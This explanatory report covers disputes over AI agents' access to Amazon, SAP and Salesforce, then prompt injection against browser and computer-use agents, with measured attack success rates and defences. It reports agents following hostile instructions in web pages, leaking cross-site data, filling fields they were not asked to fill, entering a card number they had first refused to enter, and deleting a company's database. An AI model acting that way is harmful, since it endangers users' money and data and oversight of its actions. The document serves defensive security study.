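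An owner that wants to keep agents out has more control over its API than over its web pages. It can cap API requests, remove an operation or reject a credential. A browser agent in a signed-in session is harder to stop because it sends the same kinds of requests as the customer's own browser. One simple way to make the agent identifiable is for its developer to add its name to the user-agent string, a short text that a browser sends with each request to identify itself. The website can then block the agent. But this works only if the developer cooperates, and Perplexity declined to identify Comet's agent to Amazon in this way, according to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026).

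On the evening of Sunday 20 September 2026, Amazon began blocking Muse, a personal assistant from Meta that could shop on Amazon for its users (Constantin, 2026, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*). Meta had just launched Muse and had refused Amazon's request to remove the Amazon shop from it. People who sent Muse to the shop got a message saying that an unauthorised agent's access violated the Conditions of Use they had accepted.

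Amazon objected that Meta had never told it Muse would visit the shop, that Muse did not identify itself, and that it appeared to capture and store customers' credentials. Amazon evidently had another way to recognise Muse, since it blocked the agent. Meta had said at launch that passwords and payment methods went into secure storage, where Muse could use them but not see them. The two companies' claims about credentials could both be true, because Amazon's complaint was partly about storage and Meta's statement was about what Muse could see.

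Amazon also has a commercial reason to object. According to Constantin, it told Business Insider that agents bypass the personalised parts of its pages and show people products without regard to their shopping history. Its spokesperson compared Muse to a food delivery app, saying such an app should respect a restaurant's decision not to take part. The comparison supports the idea that a business can choose its partners, but it fits less well because a Muse user may already have an Amazon account and want help using it.

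### SAP's rule for agents

SAP's software handles finance, purchasing and stock for many large companies, so it is often the system of record for invoices. SAP's API policy, published on 27 April 2026, lets customers use published APIs for the purposes described in SAP's documentation, such as exchanging data with another application (SAP, 2026). Customers may not use SAP's internal APIs unless the documentation or SAP itself permits it.

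Section 2.2.2 prohibits connecting SAP's APIs to generative AI, or to fully or partly autonomous systems, that "plan, select, or execute sequences of API calls", except through "SAP-endorsed architectures, data services, or service-specific pathways" intended for the purpose. It also restricts scraping and the large-scale extraction or copying of data. SAP may monitor how customers use its APIs, and it may slow, suspend or end access if they break the rules. Customers may not get around the controls with proxies, custom code or "impersonation techniques".

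SAP's restriction depends on how a program decides which calls to make. A conventional program that reads a table and sends one request per invoice follows a sequence that a programmer fixed in advance. An agent might search for the supplier, find two similar names, request both records and then decide which to use. The restriction covers the agent even if both programs create the same invoice.

The terminal agent and the general API tool, which had low costs and high success rates in Bechard and colleagues' tests, would break SAP's rule if they called its APIs directly. A customer could still have an agent write a program, check it and run it unchanged every week. On a plain reading, the finished program is not an AI system that plans calls, but SAP's text does not address this case.

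In slides for customers, SAP says they don't have to use Joule, its own AI assistant. They can use any outside AI platform that connects through an SAP-endorsed architecture based on open protocols such as A2A and MCP. Techzine's summary, that external agents may no longer use SAP's APIs, leaves out these endorsed routes.

The two protocols give an outside agent different amounts of control. With A2A, it can pass the task to one of SAP's Joule agents, which then works in SAP's software. With MCP, it can choose among prepared tools itself. SAP's MCP Gateway lets a customer turn existing APIs into such tools, register an agent and give it a credential with limited scope. The gateway can also limit how often an agent calls a tool, and it records the calls. If the purchasing system in the invoice job ran on SAP, the policy would apply roughly as follows:

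| How the invoices get into SAP | Position under the April policy |
|---|---|
| A fixed program calls a published API | SAP allows this for documented purposes |
| An outside agent plans and sends the calls itself | SAP prohibits this outside an endorsed route |
| An outside agent uses tools in the MCP Gateway | SAP endorses this route |
| An outside agent passes the job to Joule through A2A | SAP endorses this route |
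| An outside agent types the invoices into SAP's screens | The policy does not clearly cover this |

Anyone can build an agent that supports MCP, an open protocol, but SAP still decides which access routes it endorses. The available tools may also lack something the job needs, as the prepared tools in Bechard and colleagues' tests often did. SAP's gateway could reduce this problem because customers can build tools for their own processes, though building them takes work.

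### SAP's reasons and its customers' objections

SAP gives stability and security as its main reasons for the policy. According to its slides, automated AI traffic is growing several times faster than human activity and arrives in unpredictable bursts. SAP argues that its APIs, which were built for ordinary requests and responses, cannot absorb these bursts. It also warns of "shadow agents", which employees connect without the security team's knowledge. ASUG (2026), the association of SAP users in the Americas, also identifies traffic volume as one of the main causes of the policy.

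SAP's chief executive, Christian Klein, made the same case. ERP Today's *SAP API Policy Raises New Questions About ERP Integration and AI Access* quotes him on the need to slow down an API when it receives millions of calls. That is a sound reason for rate limits, but rate limits work on any kind of program. The policy already provides for them, and a separate clause prohibits any use that puts performance, stability or security at risk. Call volume alone therefore does not explain why agents need their own rule.

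Security is a better argument for a rule about agents. A conventional program makes the calls its programmer chose, while an agent with a broad credential may make a call nobody expected, as when an agent deleted PocketOS's database through Railway's API. A gateway that gives each agent a narrow credential and records its calls would reduce that danger. But a customer could get similar protection from another company's gateway, and SAP does not explain in its slides why only the routes it endorses are safe enough.

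DSAG, the German-speaking SAP user group, responded two days after SAP published its policy. In *New SAP API Policy* (2026), DSAG accepted that SAP had legitimate security concerns but thought the restrictions seemed to go beyond what was technically necessary. Its most immediate objection was that SAP defines its published APIs by reference to an online catalogue and product documentation, whose contractual status DSAG considered unclear. If SAP can change those pages, a customer cannot be sure that an API it relies on today will have the same status next year.

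DSAG also wanted to know which APIs and partner products the policy affected. It explained that partners' add-on products often use undocumented interfaces, so a customer may depend on such an interface without knowing it. According to DSAG's information, SAP did not intend to disturb existing integrations and would apply the policy mainly to new customers and contracts at first. DSAG asked SAP to write this protection for existing integrations into the policy itself. It was still unclear what would happen when a customer renewed its contract.

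Many of DSAG's member companies already had AI pilot projects that used SAP's APIs. DSAG was concerned that the companies could not tell whether the rules would allow them to put these projects into regular use. It asked for longer transition periods and practical help, and opposed any unilateral or retroactive change to customers' rights.

SAP addresses some of this in later slides, where it promises to discuss a customer's use before restricting it and says there are no automatic blocks or penalties. SAP also confirms that customers can keep interfaces they have built themselves, although the code behind them must follow the policy when it calls SAP's own APIs. These assurances are useful, but promises in a presentation protect customers less than the contract terms DSAG asked for.

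### The patch of 9 June

SAP did introduce one technical block, on 9 June 2026, but it applied only to ODP-RFC, an interface that lets other systems copy large amounts of data out of SAP, for example into a data warehouse for analysis. ASUG explains that the block is a patch that stops noncompliant calls through this interface. Customers can still extract data with the same underlying service through OData, a more widely used way of making requests over the web.

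Customers could first run a self-assessment tool to check whether they were affected. Those that did not use ODP-RFC to send data to outside products could install the patch at once. The others could plan a replacement with SAP's help and suspend the patch until 31 December 2026. SAP said ODP-RFC was the only interface it had so far classified as unpermitted.

Some coverage made the change appear broader than it was. Forrester's *SAP Is Attempting To Become The Gatekeeper Of Enterprise AI* (2026) warned customers that enforcement would begin in three weeks. It listed the restrictions on agents, data extraction and workarounds, then gave 9 June as the start date. The sentence containing the date specifies the patch for ODP-RFC, but a quick reader could conclude that SAP would cut off outside agents that day. An agent that created invoices through a published API on 10 June could have been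 breaking SAP's policy, but this patch would not have stopped it.

### Charging for access

Many business applications charge by the number of people with an account. If an agent using one account does the work of five clerks, the software's owner may lose four subscriptions while its servers handle at least as much work as before. Charging for agents would replace that income, but it would also make browser agents more attractive, because they can use an account the customer already pays for.

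SAP has charged for access by other programs before. DSAG points to SAP's Digital Access Model, which charges for certain types of document that outside software creates in SAP. A customer whose contract counted supplier invoices this way could pay for each of the 200 invoices in the clerk's folder, whether a script or an agent entered them. DSAG understood that SAP planned a fair-use model for its APIs and asked for the details in writing. According to Techzine, Klein has assured customers that they do not have to pay for access to their own data, but that assurance does not cover what SAP might charge for letting an agent act on the data.

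Forrester's *SAP Sapphire 2026* (2026) reports that customers can run SAP's own Joule agents without charge until 31 December 2026. Forrester expects a "pricing cliff" in 2027 and criticised SAP in May for not discussing it. The free period ends on the same day as the option to suspend the ODP-RFC patch. A customer that moves its work to SAP's endorsed routes during 2026 may therefore have less bargaining power when it learns the price. But the size of any increase is unknown, and SAP may have reason to keep it small while customers are still choosing between agents.

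Salesforce may also charge outside agents, despite opening its functions to them. The Information reported in October 2026 that the company planned to have these agents register and would later charge for their access. If the report is right, registration would let Salesforce measure how much each agent uses its software, which it would need to do before billing for that use. Registration could also help with security by letting Salesforce cut off one faulty agent without blocking the rest.

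Salesforce and SAP may therefore end up with similar arrangements. SAP began by restricting the route and has left the price uncertain, while Salesforce opened the route first and, according to the report, would set the price later. The cost of each completed job matters more to a customer than whether either company calls itself open. In the earlier example, entering an invoice cost $0.99 in total with a terminal agent and $1.50 with the clerk, so an access fee of 51 cents per invoice would remove the saving.

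### A Salesforce agent on SAP's screens

The two companies' approaches came into conflict in the autumn of 2026, when Salesforce showed an agent at a conference that entered suppliers in SAP without a person typing. The demonstration started an argument about whether it broke SAP's April policy, according to *Bitka za uporabniško izkušnjo se seli na področje umetne inteligence* (2026), a report in the Slovenian computer magazine Monitor.

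Salesforce said in its defence that the agent had worked through the ordinary user interface with service accounts, which are accounts set up for programs, and had not called SAP's protected interfaces. Monitor reports that some experts thought this obviously violated the spirit of SAP's policy, while others considered it an unregulated grey area. The magazine does not name the experts or report a response from SAP to the demonstration.

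Salesforce has a reasonable argument based on the policy's wording. The policy covers APIs, which SAP defines as "application programming interfaces, extensions, and related data transmission interfaces", and a screen for employees is not an obvious example of any of these. SAP could answer that clicking "Save" in many web applications makes the browser send a request to an interface behind the page, so an agent that clicks it uses that interface indirectly. But employees who click it do the same, and SAP plainly does not mean to prohibit that.

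SAP might also rely on its ban on using "impersonation techniques" to get around the controls. This argument would be stronger if an agent hid that it was a program. An agent using a service account that the customer openly assigned to it would be less deceptive than one working in a clerk's session. The customer's licence could still limit what that account may do, regardless of the API policy.

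If SAP's policy still doesn't cover agents that work through the screen, it will push some agents from the API to the browser. This could make the security problem worse. Bechard and colleagues found that a browser agent's changes are harder to audit, so SAP would get less useful records than if it had admitted the agent through an API. SAP could avoid this by making the endorsed routes cheap and complete enough that customers prefer them.

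### Amazon's case against Perplexity

SAP can enforce its policy through its contracts with customers. Amazon tried to stop an agent's developer directly. In November 2025, it sued Perplexity in a federal court in California, using a law against computer hacking, over the Assistant, the agent in Perplexity's Comet browser.

In *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc*, Judge Milan Smith (2026) writes that Perplexity's Comet browser ran on the user's own computer. When a user asked for a product on Amazon, Comet's AI agent, the Assistant, took screenshots of the browser and sent them to Perplexity's servers, which sent back instructions for navigating the site. Before Comet's release, Amazon told Perplexity's chief executive that Perplexity's AI products could not use Amazon's shop, and it repeated this after the release. Amazon at first identified and blocked the Assistant. The companies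 disagree about whether Perplexity then knowingly changed the user-agent string.

Amazon relied mainly on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA). Congress passed the original version in 1984 to deal with hacking, and the law allows companies to sue as well as prosecutors to bring charges. Amazon had to show that Perplexity intentionally accessed a computer without authorisation or beyond what it was allowed, that it obtained information from a protected computer as a result, and that this caused losses of at least $5,000 within a year. Amazon also sued under a similar Californian law.

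District Judge Maxine Chesney initially called the case close, but on 9 March 2026 she granted Amazon a preliminary injunction, an order that restrains a defendant before trial. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) explains her reasoning that Perplexity needed Amazon's permission to enter the password-protected accounts, and that the account holders' permission was not enough. She also accepted Amazon's evidence that its staff had spent many hours building tools to detect and block Comet, at a cost well above $5,000.

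The order barred Perplexity from using AI agents in the protected parts of Amazon's systems and from creating or taking over accounts for that purpose. It also required the company to destroy the Amazon data it had obtained, as eWeek's *Amazon Wins Injunction Against Perplexity Over Comet Browser Access* reports. The judge delayed the order for a week so that Perplexity could appeal. The Ninth Circuit Court of Appeals put the order on hold before it took effect, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026).

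### The arguments on appeal

Amazon's best argument was that Perplexity's servers directed the Assistant, so Perplexity was responsible for its actions. A user might ask only for a certain product, and the agent would then move through the shop by itself. Perplexity had compared its behaviour to that of "an efficient human shopper". Amazon distinguished the Assistant from a conventional browser, which displays pages while the user decides where to go. In its brief, Amazon called Comet "a textbook violation" of federal and state law (Konnath, 2026, *Amazon Urges 9th Circ. To Uphold Block On Perplexity AI Bot*).

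Perplexity replied that its computers had never entered Amazon's, because Amazon sent its pages to the user's computer and screenshots went to Perplexity only afterwards. It compared the Assistant to Apple's Safari browser, which can fill in a customer's address and payment details at checkout without making Apple the visitor, and said that software has no intentions apart from the user's. Perplexity also accused Amazon of trying to stifle rivals to its own AI tools and to keep showing shoppers advertisements, as Atkins (2026) reports in *Amazon's Bot Ban Aims To Stifle AI Rivals, 9th Circ. Told*. Amazon had launched its own agents in 2025.

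Five organisations, including the digital rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation and Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, filed a brief supporting Perplexity's technical account. They explained that only the browser communicates with the website's server, and that the Assistant analyses a page the browser has already received and may send information about it to Perplexity. Judge Smith quoted this explanation at length as the clearest description of the system. Civil liberties groups and trade associations for retailers, airlines, publishers and software companies also filed briefs.

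The hearing on 11 June seemed to go badly for Perplexity. The judges challenged Perplexity's comparison with ordinary browsers but had difficulty with both sides' arguments, according to Bloomberg Law's *Perplexity’s Bid for AI Bot Access to Amazon Raises Eyebrows* (2026). A news report on Stockopedia quotes Judge Eric Tung's suggestion that perhaps the user was giving Perplexity a key, and Perplexity was then entering Amazon's computers. He added that much of the case depended on finding the right analogy.

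### Why the court decided that the user "accesses" Amazon

On 4 August the three judges cancelled the injunction and returned the case to the district court. They concluded that Amazon was unlikely to prove access, the first element of its claim.

The CFAA applies to "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer, which means a person or a company. The Assistant is a tool, however advanced, so it cannot break the law itself. The question was whether Perplexity used the tool to access Amazon's computers. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court had interpreted access as entering a computer system or a part of it, such as a file or database. Perplexity received screenshots and sent instructions, but the judges did not think this amounted to entering Amazon's servers. On the facts before them, the user accessed Amazon with the Assistant's help.

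The judges supported this conclusion with the rule of lenity, under which courts resolve real ambiguity in a criminal law in the defendant's favour. The rule matters even in a civil case because the CFAA must mean the same thing in civil and criminal cases. If Perplexity were illegally accessing Amazon's servers, its customers might be guilty of helping it. The judges thought it unlikely that Congress had meant to expose people to prosecution for using a shopping assistant in their own accounts.

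The concern about users is the strongest part of the reasoning. The distinction between entering a server and sending instructions is easier to dispute. A user who asks for the cheapest suitable printer paper chooses the goal, but Perplexity's servers may determine which pages the agent opens and which paper it puts in the basket. Judge Tung joined the decision for Perplexity, but his comparison with a key describes this division of work fairly well. It makes little practical difference to Amazon whether the instructions travel through the customer's computer or come straight from Perplexity.

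Where the browser runs could therefore matter in later cases. The judges relied partly on the fact that Perplexity did not communicate directly with Amazon's servers, but with a remote browser like Operator's, the developer's own server connects to the website. A developer could still argue that the user controls the remote browser, but the August decision does not settle that question.

### *Facebook v. Power Ventures*

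Amazon's main precedent was a 2016 decision by the same court. Power Ventures ran a website where people could see their contacts from several social networks together. For a promotion, it had messages sent to its users' friends within Facebook. It continued after Facebook told it to stop, and the court found it liable under the CFAA even though Facebook's users had agreed to share the promotion.

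Power Ventures and Perplexity, the maker of Comet, both acted with account holders' permission after the website's owner had refused permission. Amazon argued that users' permission should not be enough for Perplexity, since it had not been enough for Power Ventures.

Judge Smith found that the 2016 Power Ventures decision did not settle the question of access, on which Amazon's case now depended. The judges in 2016 had assumed without discussion that Power Ventures accessed Facebook, and had mostly analysed whether that access was authorised. Their description also implied that the company had reached Facebook's servers itself. He also did not consider Perplexity's preferred precedent, *Meta v. BrandTotal* (2022), a perfect match. In that case, a browser extension passively collected data that Facebook had already sent to its users, whereas the Assistant appeared to do more than collect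 data.

The August decision leaves *Power Ventures* in force. If an owner can prove that an agent's developer accessed the owner's computers, the user's permission may still not protect the developer. Perplexity won because Amazon was unlikely to prove access, and the judges did not decide whether users can authorise an agent that the website's owner has banned.

### What remains open

The judges stressed that their decision was narrow. They left open whether different facts could show that Perplexity controlled the Assistant closely enough to count as entering Amazon's servers itself. They also did not decide whether Perplexity could be liable for the agent's actions in other ways, including under tort law, which covers wrongs such as interfering with property or with someone else's contract. They rejected Amazon's claim under California law for the same reason as the federal one.

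Amazon's evidence of harm was also weak. Amazon argued that the Assistant might not choose the best price, product or delivery method, and so might damage customers' opinion of its store. Judge Smith considered this harm more abstract than in an earlier case, where customers would not have received goods they had ordered. He also found it unclear how far users would hold the Assistant responsible for a worse experience, since they had chosen to use it. Amazon's expert described security risks, but only one of his examples involved a shopping site, and that site was not Amazon. Perplexity said it had dealt with the risks. Better evidence could change this part of the case without changing the interpretation of the CFAA.

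On 18 August, Amazon asked for a larger group of the court's judges to rehear the case, according to Yona's (2026) legal commentary for FindLaw. Amazon argued that the decision had weakened website owners' ability to set terms for "powerful, fast-evolving, and potentially destructive AI agents" (MediaPost, *Amazon Presses Perplexity Shopping Agent Ban*, 2026). It also argued that the judges had applied the wrong standard of review (Mealey's, *Amazon Asks Ninth Circuit For En Banc Review Of Agentic AI Injunction*, 2026). An appeals court normally overturns a preliminary injunction only if the lower court used the wrong legal rule or applied the right one unreasonably.

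The Software & Information Industry Association supported the request for a rehearing. MLex's *Software group backs rehearing in Amazon case against Perplexity AI* (2026) reports that the association believed the decision left "profound uncertainty" about when an agent's operator is responsible for what the agent does. The association also thought the judges had overlooked evidence of Perplexity's control over the Assistant. The objection about responsibility is more serious than the claim that Amazon lost control of its shop, because somebody has to be responsible when an agent orders the wrong goods or misuses an account. But the judges had expressly left room for other kinds of liability.

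The court rejected Amazon's latest request on 10 September, leaving the August decision in place, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). On 21 September, the day after it began blocking Muse, Amazon filed an amended complaint against Perplexity. Constantin reports that Amazon now relies on contract law instead of hacking law. Amazon also accuses Perplexity of making a claim to the appeals court that was inconsistent with evidence from Perplexity's own servers. If Amazon can prove this, it may be able to argue that the August decision was based on an incomplete account of the facts.

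In a footnote to the August decision, Judge Smith wrote that the ruling did not affect Amazon's ability to regulate access through its terms of service for users, which left contracts as a possible alternative. These terms are easiest to enforce against the customers who accepted them. To use them against an agent's developer, an owner would generally have to show that the developer had also accepted them or had wrongfully caused customers to break them.

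Contracts can therefore put the risk on the agent's user. If the clerk sends an agent into a supplier's portal, her employer may have agreed to a ban on automated access. The supplier could then suspend the employer's account even if the agent's developer had broken no law. Before automating work in another company's portal, an employer should check the portal's terms, ask for permission if they are unclear, and make sure a person can still do the job if the supplier blocks the agent.

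## Hostile instructions in the pages and files an agent reads

An agent allowed into a supplier's portal still has to read whatever the supplier, or anyone else who can write there, has put on the page. Some of it may be a prompt injection, meant to steer the agent away from what its user wants. Unlike the loss of PocketOS's database, prompt injection requires an attacker, but the attacker does not need a password or access to the user's computer.

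### One stream of text

A language model receives its input as a single sequence of tokens. In the invoice job, the sequence starts with the harness's standing instructions and the clerk's request. The harness then adds the text of every PDF and web page the agent opens, along with any screenshots. The model chooses its next action based on the whole sequence.

The harness can label each part of the model's input with its origin, and developers train models to give the clerk's words more weight than a PDF's. But the labels are also input, and the model has only a learned tendency to respect them, which no code enforces. The purchasing system, like other conventional software, has its instructions in its own code, so it treats whatever somebody types in an invoice's "notes" field as data. Databases used to have a weakness similar to the model's, which programmers largely fixed by sending commands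 and values separately. Today's language models have no equally reliable way to separate instructions from data.

The agent also cannot ignore every instruction it reads, because ordinary documents contain many legitimate ones. An invoice may include a request to quote a reference number, and a company's accounting guide may list which cost centre to use. An instruction in the guide has the clerk's authority if she has told the agent to follow the guide, but the same instruction in a supplier's PDF does not. The model has to infer this difference from context, and it can get it wrong.

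### From a wrong answer to a wrong action

If a chatbot without tools reads a hostile document, the likely harm is a misleading answer, which the user may notice. An agent in a signed-in session can act on what it reads. If it follows instructions from the sender of an invoice instead of the clerk's, the company might pay the wrong bank account, or a stranger might receive its other suppliers' prices. If the agent can also change files, the clerk might lose the whole folder. The purchasing system would record any change the agent makes there as the clerk's, because the agent is signed in as her.

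An attacker does not have to choose a particular victim. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 notes that one hostile email sent to a thousand inboxes can reach every agent that reads them. The card describes any agent as exposed if the agent can both read private data and act for its user.

Browser agents also weaken the same-origin policy, which browsers have applied since 1995 to stop one website from reading another's data. Under this policy, a page open in one tab cannot read the purchasing system in the next, but an agent that works across tabs can read both. Darinor's *The Same-Origin Policy Is Only as Strong as Your Browser Agent* (2026) describes how University of Washington researchers tested seven browsers with agents. In four of them, an injection on one page could make the agent reach another site's data.

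Other researchers have found similar flaws in released products. The security firm LayerX got all six AI browser tools it tested to leak data, and most of the vendors had not fixed the flaw by the end of June 2026 (Horne, 2026, *AI browsers were tricked into revealing passwords with a shockingly simple approach*). Within ten days in July, four research teams disclosed attacks on AI agents, including one on Claude's Chrome extension. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) traces all four to the same underlying flaw.

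### Early measurements

A demonstration shows only that an attack is possible. To show how often it works, researchers report an attack success rate, the share of attempts in which the agent does what the attacker wanted. The rate depends heavily on what they count as success, how many attempts they allow and whether the attacker can adapt.

*VPI-Bench* (Cao, Lim and colleagues, 2025) contains 306 test cases on imitations of five services for shopping, travel, news, messaging and email. In each case, the agent received a harmless task and encountered a visible hostile instruction while doing it. The attacks did not adapt to the agent. An attack counted as successful if at least two of three language models, given the agent's log, classified the harmful task as completed. The majority classification matched human judgements of completion 95% of the time.

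The attacks succeeded in 0% to 51% of cases, depending on the service, against two Claude models (Sonnet 3.5 and Sonnet 3.7) that had access to files and a command line. Against six models running in an open-source browser harness, they succeeded in 17% to 100% of cases. These rates are historical, since all the models are from 2025 or earlier.

Cao and colleagues credit the lower attack success rates for agents with file access to Anthropic's extra defences, but this doesn't fully explain their figures. Sonnet 3.7 was the only model they tested both with file access and in the browser harness. On the shopping site, attacks succeeded 32% of the time with file access and 100% in the browser harness. On email the rate was 37% for both, and on messaging it was 46% with file access and 17% in the browser harness. The two kinds of agent also faced different cases, so the comparison cannot isolate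 the effect of the defences.

The results also depended on the user's task. Gemini 2.5 Pro attempted the harmful task in 97% of cases when it had to reply to emails, but in 17% when it only had to summarise them. Cao and colleagues suggest that a request to send something looks more plausible to an agent that is already sending messages. This matters for the invoice job because the agent's legitimate work is to enter payment details from other people's documents.

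### The same model in different harnesses

*Harness Matters*, the November 2026 study by Wu and colleagues, tested how much the program around the model affects the model's resistance to attacks. They ran seven models, from GPT-4o to GPT-5.2, in six configurations of open-source web agents. Of the 505 attack tasks, 160 had the user ask for something harmful, 158 used prompt injection, and 187 used deceptive page designs. The attacks came from earlier research and did not adapt to the agent. The test pages recorded whether the agent had done something unsafe, such as submitting sensitive information.

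An agent can also avoid harm by being too clumsy to finish the task. To avoid counting this as a defence, Wu and colleagues gave each agent a harmless version of every task and excluded the attacks whose harmless version it could not complete. The attack success rate is then

successful attacks / (successful attacks + successful defences).

It was 32.55% across all three kinds of attack and 33.54% for prompt injection alone. GPT-4o resisted 84% of all attacks in a harness called Agent-E but only 43% in another, Skyvern 2.0.

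The success rate of prompt injections depended more on the harness than on the model. Averaged over the seven models, it ranged from 8% in the most resistant harness to 49% in the least resistant. Averaged over the six harnesses, it ranged only from 28% to 38% across models. A model that refuses harmful requests from its user may still follow them when they appear on a web page. Claude Opus 4.5 obeyed only 3% of harmful requests from users but followed 36% of the injections.

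Agents also took unsafe actions on some test pages that contained no hostile instruction, only an unnecessary field or button that they should have left alone. Agents in the SeeAct harness took the unsafe action on 50% of these pages in the injection set, compared with 49% of pages with an injection. They seem to have filled in whatever fields the form contained. Better detection of hostile text would not prevent this, so the harness also has to check whether each action serves the user's request.

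Wu and colleagues tested this idea by changing one part of a harness at a time, using GPT-4o and 100 sampled tasks. They measured the share of attacks stopped at a particular stage, out of those that earlier stages had not stopped.

| Change to the harness | Stage | Share stopped before | Share stopped after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show the model every page element instead of a filtered selection | Reading the page | 57% | 51% |
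| Remove the reminder to keep to the user's goal | Planning | 71% | 54% |
| Give the planning model the user's original request | Planning | 19% | 44% |

The last change takes little effort, and it addresses a weakness of harnesses that divide the work among several models. One model may include a page's hostile instruction in its summary, and the next may treat that summary as a trusted plan. If the second model also has the clerk's request, it can compare the summary with that request.

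More capable harnesses were not necessarily safer. Skyvern 2.0 could do 85% of the tasks but resisted only 58% of the attacks, while Agent-E could do 61% of the tasks and resisted 80% of the attacks. Ordinary failures can also lead an agent to do something it had refused to do. One agent refused to enter a card number in a job application but missed the confirmation that the form had gone through, so it kept retrying and eventually entered the number.

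Wu and colleagues also tested two commercial systems with their default models. Injections succeeded 17% of the time against Claude Computer Use with Haiku 4.5 and 14% of the time against Gemini Computer Use with Gemini 3.7 Flash. Most of the open-source harnesses had higher rates, but Skyvern 1.0 had a lower rate than either commercial system.

### Training and detectors

Developers try to train models to resist injected instructions. On its page about browser defences, Anthropic describes placing injections in simulated web content and rewarding Claude for recognising them and refusing to comply. This training changes the model's tendencies, so it helps in every harness, but it cannot guarantee a refusal. Anthropic also employs people to look for new attacks because they still find more inventive ones than automated systems do.

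The second defence is a detector, a separate program that scans material before the agent acts on it. Anthropic's detectors look for hostile instructions in text, images and interface elements, and change Claude's behaviour when they find any. According to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots*, Microsoft uses a detector called Prompt Shields, along with "spotlighting", which marks untrusted input so the model can tell it apart from instructions. Marking helps with the problem of authority, but the model still has to follow the marks.

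Anthropic's tests of its Chrome extension in late 2025 show how much detectors can vary. An automated attacker that combined known techniques had 100 attempts in each test environment. It succeeded in 8.0% of attempts against Opus 4.5 alone, 7.6% with the extension's original safeguards, and 1.4% with improved ones. For the older Sonnet 4, the improved safeguards cut the rate from 13.8% to 2.0%. In this test, improving the safeguards reduced the attacker's success rate more than using the better model did.

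Instructions in the prompt are a weaker defence. When Cao and colleagues added a warning about attacks to each agent's system prompt, the attacks succeeded less often for some combinations of model and service and more often for others.

Detectors also raise false alarms. Suppose one invoice in 10,000 is hostile, and a detector catches 90% of hostile invoices but wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. Out of 10,000 invoices, it would flag about 100 harmless ones and probably the hostile one. A clerk who had to review every flag would soon expect them all to be mistakes. Making a detector more sensitive generally catches more hostile invoices but also flags more harmless ones.

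### Results from 2026

Anthropic's September 2026 system card gives the attack rates for Fable 5.1 in three settings. The coding figures are for the stronger of two attackers.

| Setting | How the attacks were made | Attempts per scenario | Without detectors | With safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | An automated attacker trained on the same 40 scenarios | 200 | 56.87% of attempts, 38 of 40 scenarios | 12.80%, 36 of 40 |
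| Computer use | An automated attacker optimised on the same 14 scenarios | 200 | 0.07%, 2 of 14 | 0.07%, 2 of 14 |
| Browser, in Claude Cowork | Attacks that worked on the older Opus 4.7, reused | 10 | 2.64%, 10 of 110 | 0%, 0 of 110 |

In the first two settings, the safeguards are detectors that inspect what the agent reads. In the browser, Anthropic also used a second program that can block a dangerous action before the harness carries it out. Cowork always runs the detectors.

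The coding figure comes from a deliberately harsh test. A real attacker usually cannot practise on the exact task, and making 200 attempts would risk discovery. When a request looks like a cybersecurity risk, Anthropic's safeguards pass it from Fable 5.1 to an older model, Opus 4.8. This happened to about 64% of the requests in the coding test, and every successful attack was against the older model, so the safeguard made the agent more vulnerable to hostile instructions. Anthropic says it is working on how its classifiers interact.

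None of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 itself answered led to a successful attack. This is encouraging, but the safeguards may have diverted the most dangerous requests, leaving Fable 5.1 with the easier ones.

Agents that work from the screen have become much better at resisting hostile instructions. In February 2026, a single attack on Opus 4.6 in a graphical interface succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards. With 200 attempts the figure was 78.6%, and safeguards reduced it only to 57.1%, VentureBeat reports. Seven months later, only two of 2,800 attempts against Fable 5.1 succeeded. The attacker and the scenarios may have changed, but a difference this large is hard to explain by test design alone.

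If the 110 browser scenarios were a random sample of all possible ones, seeing no failures would still be consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 2.7% (0.973¹¹⁰ ≈ 0.05). The true rate could be higher, because the scenarios were not a random sample and the attackers had no chance to adapt to Fable 5.1 or its safeguards.

The system card's best evidence for comparing companies comes from the security firm Gray Swan. It selected 1,804 attacks from public competitions that worked on several models, and ran them in 37 scenarios. An attack succeeded if it caused serious harm, such as leaking private data or making an unintended payment. Within 15 attempts, an attacker succeeded 1.0% of the time against Fable 5.1 and 9.2% against Gemini 3.7 Flash, the most resistant model from another developer. Rates for most of the others were between 24% and 53%. The Claude models ran without their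 special detectors, while the other companies' public services may have included some.

Such scores go out of date as attackers learn. In July, the attack success rate against Opus 5 on Gray Swan's test was 2.0% within 15 attempts, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. By September it was 4.8%, after Anthropic's report had added nine scenarios and 670 attacks from Gray Swan. Anthropic had also changed the test conditions, but the new attacks probably explain much of the rise.

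Buyers have less test data from other developers. VentureBeat compared safety documents from spring 2026 and found that Anthropic had published injection tests for four settings, OpenAI had published a single score for known attacks through connectors, and Google had published no injection tests for its Gemini 3 models. Fable 5.1 is no longer Anthropic's newest model, since Anthropic announced its successor on 9 November in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

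### Why a low rate may still matter

Suppose each attempt has a probability p of success and the attempts are independent. The probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

P = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

If each attack has a 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 100 independent attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%. Reducing the success rate to 0.1% lowers this to about 10%, but 1,000 attempts raise it back to 63%. Sending another email costs almost nothing, so a rate that would be excellent for ordinary errors can be poor protection against an attacker who keeps trying.

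The formula usually overstates the success rate of repeated attempts at the same tasks, because real attempts are rarely independent. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that in late 2025, attacks on that model succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with a hundred. If the attempts had been independent, the rates would have been 38% for ten and 99% for a hundred. Some scenarios were probably much easier to attack than others, so many of the extra attempts went into scenarios where the model was resistant. The Fable 5.1 browser test without safeguards had the same pattern. At 2.64% per attempt, ten independent attempts would have broken about 24% of the scenarios, but the actual attempts broke only 9%.

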